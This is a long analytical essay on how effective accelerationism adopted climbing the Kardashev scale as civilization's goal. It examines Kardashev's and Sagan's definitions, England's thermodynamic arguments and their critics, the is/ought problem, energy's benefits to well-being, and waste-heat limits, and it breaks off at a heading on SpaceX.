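# Climbing the Kardashev scale as the goal of civilization in effective accelerationism

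## The Kardashev scale and how e/acc made it a goal

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance faster, and they oppose most proposals to slow it. Its founders say civilization should climb the Kardashev scale, which comes from astronomy and ranks civilizations by the power they use. As the scale is usually described, a Type I civilization commands the power available to a planet, a Type II that of a star, and a Type III that of a galaxy. By most estimates humanity has not reached Type I, so climbing the scale means using far more energy than people use now.

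The scale began as a tool for people searching for radio signals from other stars, and Kardashev gave no advice about how much energy anyone should use.

### A ranking of possible senders

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, published the scale in 1964 in a five-page paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". According to the Space.com explainer *The Kardashev scale*, the paper is mainly a calculation of how powerful a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the day to detect it. Kardashev assumed a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions. Its signal spreads over an ever larger sphere, so reaching twice the distance takes four times the power. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), he then calculated how many bits per second could get through by dividing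 the power arriving at the receiver by a noise energy for each bit, 100 k_B T_N, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T_N is the noise temperature.

The powers he needed were far beyond anything on Earth. So Kardashev sorted the possible senders by what they might have at their disposal:

- Type I is roughly as advanced as humanity was in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts.
- Type II harnesses the energy its own star radiates, about 4 × 10^26 watts.
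- Type III possesses energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

In *What Kardashev Really Said*, Nielsen (2014) interprets Kardashev's paper to mean that Type II and III civilizations transmit while Type I civilizations like ours listen. In *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, Ćirković (2016) calls the scale a practical guideline for what searchers might expect to find, and denies that Kardashev meant it as a deep insight into the nature of alien intelligence. Kardashev described his estimates as "of no more than a tentative nature".

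Kardashev expected energy use to keep growing. He calculated that at 1% growth a year, humanity would reach the power of a star in 3,200 years and that of a galaxy in 5,800. Ćirković notes that the classification assumes rising energy use is typical of civilizations everywhere. Kardashev went further in a 1985 paper titled "On the inevitability and the possible structures of supercivilizations". But these are forecasts that help astronomers decide what to look for, and someone who thought growing energy use was a disaster could make the same forecasts and search the same part of the sky.

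### Where humanity stands

Kardashev's types lie so far apart that almost any change on Earth disappears between them. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimals. He set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17 watts and so on, with each tenth of a point standing for ten times more power. Sagan wrote no equation, but later authors put his steps into one, and it usually carries his name:

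K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Types I, II and III then fall at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts, close to Kardashev's figures for Types II and III but far above his figure for Type I.

Gurses puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, or 6.003 × 10^20 joules. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.16 × 10^7, gives an average power of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.28. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a present K of 0.73.

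Because the scale is logarithmic, humanity's rating of 0.73 means that it uses only about a fifth of one percent of the power of Sagan's Type I. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the ways astronomers might detect alien technology, extrapolates the growth rate since 1975 and projects that humanity will reach Type I around the year 2500. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives all life on Earth a K of 0.89, which by Sagan's formula is roughly forty times the power of human technology.

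K measures only power, which matters little to an astronomer looking for waste heat but more to someone who wants a goal for civilization. Gurses calculates that the energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, so the same energy now does around 500 billion times as much computing. That gain does not raise K. If engineers halved the energy that every machine on Earth needs, and people didn't use the savings for anything else, K would fall even though humanity was doing everything it did before. For this reason, Gurses proposes adding a second index, for efficiency, to K. The e/acc founders adopted the original scale, which does not measure efficiency.

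### Which Type I?

A goal of reaching Type I also needs a definition of Type I, and at least three are in use.

Kardashev defined Type I as roughly the level humanity had reached when he was writing. Nielsen points out that commentators who repeat that our civilization is not yet Type I are stating the opposite of what Kardashev wrote. The world's energy supply is now nearly five times his 1964 figure, so by his definition we passed Type I long ago.

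Sagan set Type I at 10^16 watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's figure. He still kept close to Kardashev's subject, describing it as power a civilization used "for interstellar communication".

Other writers mean all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Ćirković puts that at about 1.74 × 10^17 watts at the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Gurses reports that the earliest known instance of this reading dates from 1994, thirty years after Kardashev's paper. Nielsen finds it in a 2008 book by the physicist Michio Kaku, who adds control of volcanoes, weather and earthquakes. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of e/acc, also uses this reading. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he defines the first milestone as producing "the equivalent wattage" to the sunlight falling on Earth. The word "equivalent" lets power from nuclear reactors count towards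 the total.

| Whose Type I | What it means | Watts | K by Sagan's formula | Compared with 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964 | Humanity's level at the time | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 | about one fifth |
| Sagan, 1973 | A round number | 10^16 | 1.00 | about 500 times |
| Verdon, 2023 | All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 1.12 | about 9,000 times |

The Ĝ survey also uses a looser definition from the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, for whom a Type I civilization has "achieved full mastery of all its planet's resources". By that standard, humanity is nearly Type I. Numerical definitions vary too, and *The Search for Technosignatures* finds that they give humanity values between 0.55 and 0.76.

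Ćirković advises against taking the energy values literally, which is sensible for a search of the sky but works less well for a program of action. Reaching five hundred times today's power and reaching nine thousand times are different engineering projects with different side effects, and a call to "climb" leaves unclear which one to plan for and where to stop.

### From free energy to the Kardashev gradient

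The movement had a name before it adopted the Kardashev scale as its measure. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter account, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, users responded with praise, criticism and bafflement, and several asked what e/acc was.

Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Verdon was the man behind the account. He holds a doctorate in quantum machine learning and worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI hardware based on the physics of heat and random fluctuation. He told Fridman that around the time he started the company, he wrote the e/acc manifesto with a co-founder of the movement who goes by bayeslord and remains anonymous. Verdon has a commercial interest in a philosophy that calls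 for more AI, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though it does not refute them.

In July 2022 the Beff Jezos newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which remains the fullest early statement of the philosophy. The *Notes* never mention the Kardashev scale and instead discuss free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Drawing on a hypothesis called dissipative adaptation, they claim that life arose because matter that captures free energy and turns it into entropy is more likely to form. (Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state, and it rises as free energy is used up.) They describe evolution, intelligence and capitalism as further stages of the same process. The aim of e/acc is to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that find and use free energy at "grander and grander scales".

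The *Notes* also already call for expansion into space. According to the *Notes*, most free energy "lies outwards", beyond the planet and the solar system, and civilization should go and get it, in non-biological form if necessary. But they include no number for judging how well civilization is doing in a given decade. The Kardashev scale provided one, along with a formula and a series of milestones, and it already ran from planet to star to galaxy.

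The scale appears by name in another founding post, "What the F* is e/acc?", from which Fridman read aloud in the interview. The post sets four goals for civilization and calls them interdependent:

1. Increase the energy humanity can harness, or "climb the Kardashev gradient". In the short term this "almost certainly means nuclear fission".
2. Increase human flourishing through policies that favor population growth and economic growth.
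3. Create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which the post calls "the single greatest force multiplier in human history".
4. Develop transport between planets and between stars, so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth.

Energy comes first on the list, but the post does not explain which goal takes priority when they conflict. Human flourishing is listed separately, which suggests that a higher K was not meant to be the only thing that matters. When Fridman asked him for the goal of e/acc, Verdon answered that the system of humans, technology, capital and memes should become self-aware and engineer its own growth. He did not mention watts. The fairest reading is probably that growth is the goal and the Kardashev scale is how e/acc measures it. That makes the choice of measure more important, because a movement that measures its progress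 in watts will tend to treat any rise in watts as a success.

### Andreessen's thousandfold

Marc Andreessen made the best-known effective-accelerationist call for more energy in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as effective-accelerationist. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. Like Verdon, he stands to profit if AI grows quickly.

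Bradley (2023), in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, reprints the manifesto's sections on energy and markets. Andreessen calls energy "the foundational engine of our civilization" and wants it in an "upward spiral". He would first raise everyone in the world to "the energy consumption level we have", by which he appears to mean the level of rich countries, then "increase our energy 1,000x", and then give everyone else the same thousandfold increase. Nuclear fission would supply the power, followed by fusion.

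Neither of these two sections mentions the Kardashev scale, but a thousandfold increase in energy use would add exactly 0.3 to K. Starting from the world's 2025 supply, that would give 1.9 × 10^16 watts and a K of 1.03, just past Sagan's Type I. The levelling-up that Andreessen wants beforehand would raise the total further, but it would still be well short of Verdon's Type I unless the levelling-up multiplied world energy use about ninefold.

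Andreessen's reasons also differ from those in the *Notes*. He argues that more energy is good because it allows more people to live and makes their lives better, and because without it there is "darkness, starvation, and pain". His energy section does not appeal to entropy or to the will of the universe, so someone with no interest in thermodynamics could accept its argument.

### Three claims in one slogan

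Verdon gave Fridman the core thesis of e/acc: the adaptation that produced us rests on thermodynamics, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". This statement contains two claims, and e/acc needs a third before it can guide a government or a laboratory.

One claim is that nature favors growth in energy use. This is a claim about physics, and it could be true even if the growth were terrible for everyone. Kardashev held a similar view in 1985, when he wrote that supercivilizations were inevitable, but he did not say that civilizations had a duty to grow.

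A separate claim is that growth in energy use is good. Evidence about how people live with more and less energy is relevant to this, but measurements of heat or entropy can't settle it. Andreessen defends the claim in his energy section without using the physics.

The remaining claim is that people should speed up AI development to get the growth. Verdon says humanity can either build these technologies and climb the scale "with the aid of AI" or cut them off and lose the benefits. This claim is about means, and it doesn't follow from the other two because it depends on what AI would add, what it would put at risk, and what would be lost by delaying it. The founders' own list names nuclear fission as the near-term energy source, and engineers were running fission plants in the 1950s. Someone who fully shared the first goal could spend a career getting reactors built and still want AGI to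 arrive slowly.

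## The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon's case that energy growth is good starts from physics. Its steps, scattered through *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, come to four premises:

1. Matter that an outside source of energy drives tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and dissipates it, meaning that it turns the energy into heat.
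2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are cases of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore favors civilizations that use more energy.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along.

Only the premise about the will of the universe is a claim about what people should do. The others are claims about nature, for which Verdon relies on Jeremy England, a physicist who developed the theory at MIT. Verdon told Fridman that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", so that there is "a natural direction where the whole system wants to go". Physics was still a large part of his account in 2026, when Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, included a chapter of about 23 minutes called "EAC Physics Framework".

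### The Crooks relation

The word "exponentially" goes back to a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Take a molecule in water at temperature T. It moves through a series of arrangements, and along the way it releases heat Q into the water. The same series in reverse order, like a film running backwards, is also physically possible, but it is less likely:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q / kT)

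Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. The relation still holds when an outside force drives the molecule, provided the force's changes over time are also reversed for the reverse path.

A path that dissipates more is exponentially more likely than its own reverse. Verdon's argument needs it to be more likely than a different path that dissipates less, which the relation doesn't establish. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes this objection to the usual reading of England: a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reversal, but need not be more likely than "completely different routes" from the same starting point. For example, burning a library book would release a great deal of heat, and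 nobody will ever see the ash and smoke turn back into a book. Yet books sit on shelves for centuries, because paper has to get very hot before it catches fire. How often a process happens depends on the barriers to it as well as the heat it would release.

### England's bound

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this reasoning from single paths to whole conditions such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria", and then to anything that copies itself. Let g be the rate at which each replicator makes a copy, and δ the rate at which a new copy falls apart into the ingredients it came from. The ratio g/δ measures how one-way the copying is, and a one-way process has to produce entropy:

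ln(g/δ) ≤ Δs + Δq/kT

Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy for each copy, in units of k, and Δq is the heat released.

England considers an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour in the laboratory. For the decay rate he uses RNA's half-life in water, about 4 years, or 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. He takes the internal entropy change to be negligible, so each copy must release at least 10.5 kT of heat, which he gives as 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases around 10 kilocalories per mole, so it can occur. For DNA, which has a half-life of some 30 million years, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases less than that, so DNA could not copy itself this way at this speed.

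With the heat and the decay rate fixed, the bound becomes a ceiling on net growth:

g_max − δ = δ (exp(Δs + Δq/kT) − 1)

By this formula, the 10 kilocalories of heat the RNA releases would allow it to double every ten or fifteen seconds, but it takes an hour for chemical reasons that the formula leaves out. The formula sets only a maximum rate of replication for a given amount of heat. It gives no reason to expect a replicator to move towards that rate or to release more heat than it already does.

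England also points out that a replicator can raise its maximum growth rate by being less durable, since a higher δ allows a higher g for the same heat. A less durable replicator can therefore win without dissipating more, so the *Notes* are too quick to explain replication by saying that more entities consuming free energy faster is "more optimal". England's figures for the bacterium *E. coli* also fit poorly with the *Notes*. Natural selection has shaped *E. coli* for fast growth, yet when it divides it releases less than six times the minimum heat he calculates, which he finds remarkably low.

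*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) disputes even the ceiling. The paper accepts the general physics but argues that the bound does not connect the growth and decay rates biologists care about. In the bound, δ must be the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients, but real replicators mostly decay into something else, through a separate process with its own thermodynamics. The 4-year half-life in the RNA example is for breakdown by water, which doesn't restore the starting materials. With enough of the by-product pyrophosphate in the solution, true reversal can take as little as a minute per RNA unit.

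Kolchinsky then puts the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula, which gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT per division. That is less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium actually dissipates tens of billions of times as much as the minimum, so the limit is too loose to explain why bacteria grow as they do, let alone why civilizations do.

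### Dissipative adaptation

The *Notes* rely more on dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis England put forward in 2015 that covers driven matter whether or not it copies itself. For example, a clump of particles under light of a single frequency has to get over an energy barrier to change shape. If its present shape absorbs that light well, it can clear barriers that thermal motion alone would rarely get it over. If it then loses the energy as heat, it can't use that energy to change back. Changes that happen during strong absorption therefore tend to last, and after many of them the clump may look as if someone had fitted it to the light.

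In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) had already argued, without appealing to natural selection, that driven systems should tend towards organized states that are exceptionally good at reliably absorbing and dissipating energy. Their argument is the closest in this literature to Verdon's claim about driven matter.

England's 2015 version has qualifications that the *Notes* omit. It assumes that a vast number of arrangements are equally easy to reach, which he called speculative and in need of testing. It also concerns a structure's history, so something that absorbed a lot of energy while taking its present shape may absorb very little now. For example, a goblet that resonates with a loud note can shatter into pieces that absorb little of the sound. England therefore warned against assuming that dissipation always increases over time. The *Notes* assume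 this when they say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

### Tests since 2017

*Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) simulated a mixture of chemicals in an environment where only rare combinations of concentrations gave access to a strong energy supply. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017), the simulation used 25 chemicals, with random starting concentrations, reaction rates and rules for which reactions got a boost. The mixture often settled into equilibrium, but it reached states of extreme forcing, in the top 1% of what was possible, four times as often as the researchers would have expected.

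That does support a tendency to seek out energy, but only in one small simulated system and with many exceptions. England told Quanta Magazine that he wasn't claiming to have shown where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England's undergraduate research at Harvard, called any claim about biology "pure and shameless speculations". Five years later the *Notes* stated as fact that life emerged through dissipative adaptation.

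England's later work with robots based its predictions on a different quantity. Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, put three small robots inside a ring. Each had two flapping arms that did not touch the floor, so a robot could move only when it and its neighbors pushed each other. For each arrangement of the robots, the researchers measured "rattling", the disorder in how the robots moved away from that arrangement over a short time. They predicted that the probability of finding the robots in an arrangement would fall exponentially as its rattling rose.

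The results matched the prediction well. The robots spent over 99% of their time in the 0.1% of possible arrangements with the least rattling, where they performed regular "dances". When Chvykov and colleagues changed the pattern of arm movements, the robots settled into a largely different set of dances, and when they added random movements, the order disappeared. The experiment shows that researchers could predict which order would emerge without asking which arrangement dissipated the most energy. It doesn't show that matter tends to use little energy, because a vigorous dance can have low rattling if it is regular.

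More dissipation can also make biological machinery work worse. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modeled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and runs on ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation rose, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Similarly, the cycle in their model of a body clock was most regular at an intermediate level of dissipation. These results come from models with chosen parameters, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the general rule that more dissipation is better for life.

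More recent theoretical work is mixed. In *Quantum dissipative adaptation*, Valente, Brito and Werlang (2021) found that the best-adapted state in a simple quantum system was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released the most heat, as England's hypothesis predicts. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) applies the idea to another quantum model. But *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) stresses that selection far from equilibrium also depends on "frenesy", roughly how actively a system moves among its states, which is distinct from how much it dissipates.

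England's idea is a live hypothesis about some driven systems. Verdon treats it as a law about all of them.

### From molecules to markets

Even a law of driven matter would need a large extension to cover stock markets. Some researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine thought England's thesis fell short even as an account of life. Sara Walker, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, called it "necessary but not sufficient". She pointed to Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has dissipated energy for at least 300 years without becoming anything like an organism. She thinks a theory of life must also explain how living things process information. Jeremy Gunawardena of Harvard added that evolution needs structures that reproduce and whose properties affect how fast they do so. The *Notes* call evolution "a special case" of the thermodynamic principle, but the principle does not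 supply these extra conditions.

The *Notes* extend the argument to markets by analogy, saying that companies compete for resources and capitalism directs those resources to the companies that are useful to civilization. That may be a fair description, but being useful is different from dissipating energy. A factory that makes the same goods with half the electricity gains an advantage over its rivals by dissipating less. It might then expand and end up using more electricity, but whether it does is a question of economics.

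The Crooks relation doesn't support the argument at this scale either. One joule is about 2 × 10^20 kT, so even boiling a kettle is effectively irreversible, as is running a steel mill. The relation correctly predicts that neither process will run backwards, but it gives no reason to expect more steel mills to be built.

Verdon could argue from history instead. Human energy use has risen enormously, and societies that harnessed more energy have often overpowered those that harnessed less. This is a much better argument for expecting growth than the Crooks relation. But trends in human societies depend on wars, prices and policies, and they can change.

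### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all the physics is correct, the conclusion about what people should do doesn't follow from it. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the change. Verdon did this in a single sentence when he told Fridman that by the laws of physics the future is going to be "better and grander statistically". A physicist could measure "grander" in watts, but "better" is a value judgment that the laws of physics don't include.

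The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had tried to base ethics on evolution, and G. E. Moore's criticism of him in *Principia Ethica* (1903) fits e/acc closely. Moore objected to the view that we should move in the direction of evolution "simply because it is the direction of evolution". Being more evolved is different from being better, even if the same things happen to be both. Anyone can sensibly ask whether a more evolved society is a better one, and they can ask the same about a society that dissipates more energy. Moore allowed that the direction of evolution could indicate what is good if someone showed independently that evolution tends to produce good things. Verdon could make a similar case for energy use, but he would need evidence about what energy does for people, and his argument would no longer rely on thermodynamics.

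T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, observed in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. He added that "fittest" means only fittest for the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process. A reader of the *Notes* made a similar point in a comment beneath them. If a doctor declined to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil, the reader asked, would the details of the nitrogen cycle persuade you?

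Philippa Foot rejected Hume's gap in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that facts about how a species lives bear on what is good for its members. For example, an oak needs deep roots, and human beings need to be able to trust one another. But her standard is the flourishing of a particular kind of creature, so someone who adopted it would judge energy use by its effect on human lives and would have no reason to want more entropy.

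The *Notes* contain one argument that doesn't derive a value from physics alone. They call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and argue that maintaining them requires new sources of energy beyond the Earth. This argument assumes that the survival of life and intelligence is valuable, which most people accept, and treats energy as a means to it. Verdon would do better to start from this argument, but it doesn't rely on what the universe favors, and it justifies only as much energy use as survival requires.

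### If growth is inevitable

Appeals to the direction of history face an old dilemma. If growth in energy use is inevitable, it will happen whether or not anyone joins a movement for it. If people can prevent it, they need a reason to choose it other than the direction of history. The *Notes* describe a principle at work in all matter, which suggests that growth is inevitable, but they also give e/acc the goal of helping "its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it", which suggests that people can affect it.

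Verdon answers that the tendency is statistical and that belief affects the odds. He told Fridman that pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that belief in a bad future makes it more likely, and that optimism works the same way. This deals with half of the dilemma, because a likely outcome can still need help, and people who expect to fail often don't try. But if belief and effort can shift the outcome, people can also use them to make growth less likely. The likelihood of growth gives them no reason not to, because a likely outcome can be a bad one, such as heart disease in a person at high risk.

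A more careful defender might say that the trend matters for prudence, because people who resist a strong tendency usually fail and suffer badly for it. That is a sound reason to plan for the trend, but not to adopt it as a goal. Builders take account of gravity in every beam without concluding that things ought to fall, and a civilization can treat a thermodynamic trend the same way.

### A wildfire and a tumour

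Verdon calls life "a sort of fire" that hunts for free energy and tries to grow. A wildfire does this too. It releases within hours the energy that trees stored over decades, and its embers start new fires. A tumour is an even closer match, because its cells replicate, compete for resources and evolve. If growth and dissipation made something good, putting out wildfires and treating cancer would be harmful.

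The comparison with cancer came up when Verdon appeared on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2024. Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) has a six-minute chapter headed "Cancer Also Grows?". The *Notes* suggest two ways to answer it, since they describe "greater and smarter civilizations" that convert free energy to "utility", and a fire is not smart and has no use for what it burns. These answers exclude fires and tumours only by adding intelligence and usefulness to the test. People value both for their own reasons, so the argument now depends on those values where it was meant to depend on thermodynamics.

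The other answer is to count dissipation over a longer period, since the *Notes* judge systems on "sufficiently long timescales". A wildfire runs out of forest, and a tumour dies with its patient, whereas a civilization that spreads to other stars could go on dissipating energy for billions of years. This reply stays within the physics and is the better of the two. It also changes the advice, because a century of slower growth would barely reduce the total over billions of years, while an early end to the civilization would remove nearly all of it. Someone who wanted to maximize dissipation over that span would have to ask whether each acceleration made an early end more likely.

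## What more energy would take and what it would bring

Energy growth may still be worth pursuing for what energy does for people. The anthropologist Leslie White made a broad version of this case in his 1943 essay "Energy and the Evolution of Culture". He argued that the earliest societies relied almost entirely on human muscle. Farming and then fossil fuels gave people far more energy, and larger, more complex societies followed. White proposed that, other things being equal, culture advances as the energy harnessed per person per year increases, or as the tools that use it become more efficient. *Culture and Energy Usage* calls him the first social scientist to fully develop such a theory.

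White's measure counts energy per person, whereas K, Sagan's numerical version of the Kardashev scale, counts total energy. If a population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before, K rises by 0.03 and White's measure doesn't change. White also counted greater efficiency as an advance, while K ignores efficiency and rises even when people waste the extra energy, for example by leaving the lights on all night.

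A defender of K could answer that greater efficiency can increase energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it and burned more coal. If efficiency usually has this effect, total energy use will track progress fairly well in the long run. But it doesn't always. According to Stanford University (2022), energy use per person in the United States has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, largely because of better efficiency, and few people would say American technology has gone backwards since then.

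### Where the benefits level off

The case for more energy is very strong for people in poverty. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Someone with no other source of power has to carry water and grind grain by hand, and a clinic without electricity can't keep vaccines cold.

In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), the Stanford environmental scientist Rob Jackson and his colleagues looked for the point at which using more energy stops bringing benefits. According to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit*, they compared energy use in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018 with nine measures related to well-being, including life expectancy and infant mortality. Most of the measures improved steeply as energy use rose from very low levels, then flattened out between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. The world average in 2018 was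 79 gigajoules, equivalent to a continuous 2.5 kilowatts per person, and the American average was 284 gigajoules, or 9 kilowatts.

Jackson and his colleagues treat 79 gigajoules per person a year, or about 2.5 kilowatts, as enough. Dozens of countries fall below that threshold. The researchers conclude that many countries above it could use less with little or no loss of health or happiness. If eight billion people each used 2.5 kilowatts, the total would be 2 × 10^13 watts, about what humanity uses now. The world could therefore bring every country up to the threshold by sharing its present energy equally, without raising K.

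There are good replies to this study. Several of its measures have ceilings. Access to electricity cannot exceed 100%, and life expectancy can't go far beyond what the medicine of the day allows, so both would level off however useful the extra energy was. Countries also share discoveries, so a poor country can have low infant mortality partly because rich countries that use a lot of energy developed the vaccines. And a comparison between countries doesn't establish what would happen if a rich country cut its energy use by two-thirds.

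J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer, had made a more ambitious argument in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). American energy use per person rose for generations and then stopped rising in the 1970s. Hall thinks this largely explains why people never got the flying cars and other powerful machines that earlier forecasters expected. If he is right, a survey of well-being won't show the loss, because no country has these machines.

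Hall has identified a gap in the evidence but hasn't filled it. Many other things changed in the 1970s, and computing advanced enormously in the following decades without any rise in American energy use per person. The study strongly supports raising energy use in poor countries. Someone who wants rich countries to use a thousand times more energy has to explain what those countries would do with it.

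### How long the climb would take

At a steady growth rate r, the time to get from today's power to a target is:

t = ln(P_target / P_now) / ln(1 + r)

Sagan's Type I civilization would use 500 times today's 2 × 10^13 watts. At 1% growth a year, reaching that level would take about 620 years (ln 500 / ln 1.01).

| Target | Watts | At 1% a year | At 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan's Type I | 10^16 | 620 years | 270 years |
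| Verdon's Type I | 1.74 × 10^17 | 910 years | 400 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 3,100 years | 1,350 years |

The 2.3% rate comes from Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who chose it because it multiplies energy use by ten every century.

Growth at either rate has to stop before Type III. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization could not reach the power of a galaxy in anything close to Kardashev's 5,800 years. Growth on Earth runs into problems much sooner.

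### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel, for example, warms the engine, the tires, the brakes and the air the car pushes aside. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate faster.

Marc Andreessen wants to bring everyone up to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply the total by a thousand. He doesn't work out what this would do to the temperature, but the calculation needs only a few inputs:

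- **People:** 8 billion.
- **Power per person before the thousandfold increase:** 10 kilowatts, slightly above the American average.
- **The Earth's surface area:** 5.1 × 10^14 square meters.
- **Sunlight the Earth absorbs:** about 240 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night and the whole globe.

Eight billion people using 10 kilowatts each consume 8 × 10^13 watts. A thousand times that is 8 × 10^16 watts, or a K of 1.09. If the power came from fission or fusion on Earth, it would add 157 watts of heat to every square meter, on top of the 240 absorbed from sunlight, for a total of 397. A body's radiating temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it sheds, so the Earth's, now about 255 kelvin as seen from space, would rise to 255 × (397/240)^(1/4), or 289 kelvin. That is a warming of 34 °C before any feedbacks. One of the largest feedbacks would add to the warming, because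 warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat.

The same method gives the warming for other levels of energy use, assuming that all the power comes from sources such as reactors:

| Energy use | Watts | Heat added per square meter | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World supply in 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C |
| Everyone at 10 kilowatts | 8 × 10^13 | 0.16 W | 0.04 °C |
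| Sagan's Type I | 10^16 | 20 W | 5 °C |
| Andreessen's thousandfold | 8 × 10^16 | 157 W | 34 °C |
| Verdon's Type I | 1.74 × 10^17 | 341 W | 63 °C |

Under Andreessen's first step, everyone on Earth could use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and the waste heat would hardly matter. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel is a separate and much more urgent problem, which nuclear power largely avoids. His second step would make most of the planet uninhabitable if people used the energy on Earth. Verdon's Type I would heat the planet even more if reactors supplied the power.

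Murphy calculated in 2012 that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, studies the same problem for any Earth-like planet with a technological species and finds that growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. Both results assume that growth continues, and a civilization that noticed the warming could stop building reactors. But they show that a planet can't sustain this kind of growth for long on a historical scale.

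The limit is also too distant to count against e/acc's near-term advice, or to be a reason to oppose a fission plant in the 2020s. Waste heat would cause 1 °C of warming at about a hundred times today's energy use, which is two centuries away at 2.3% annual growth and more than four at 1%.

Sunlight collected on the ground adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which later becomes heat. The panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers, so it adds more on pale sand than on a dark roof. But there isn't enough sunlight for a thousandfold increase. Panels with 20% efficiency covering the whole Earth, including the oceans, would produce about 2 × 10^16 watts, a quarter of what Andreessen's plan requires.

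A civilization could also shade the planet. To cancel 157 watts per square meter, it would have to block about two-thirds of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, and crops and forests need that light.

The remaining option is to use the energy in space. A factory orbiting the Sun radiates its waste heat in all directions, and almost none of it reaches the Earth. This avoids the waste-heat limit only if the energy is used in space, since power beamed down to Earth ends up as heat on Earth. The *Notes* on e/acc's principles already urge civilization to expand outwards, so the limit is no objection to that part of the program. But beyond roughly Type I, most of the energy would have to run machines in space, and people on Earth would benefit only from what those machines sent back.

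### SpaceX's first step to Type II

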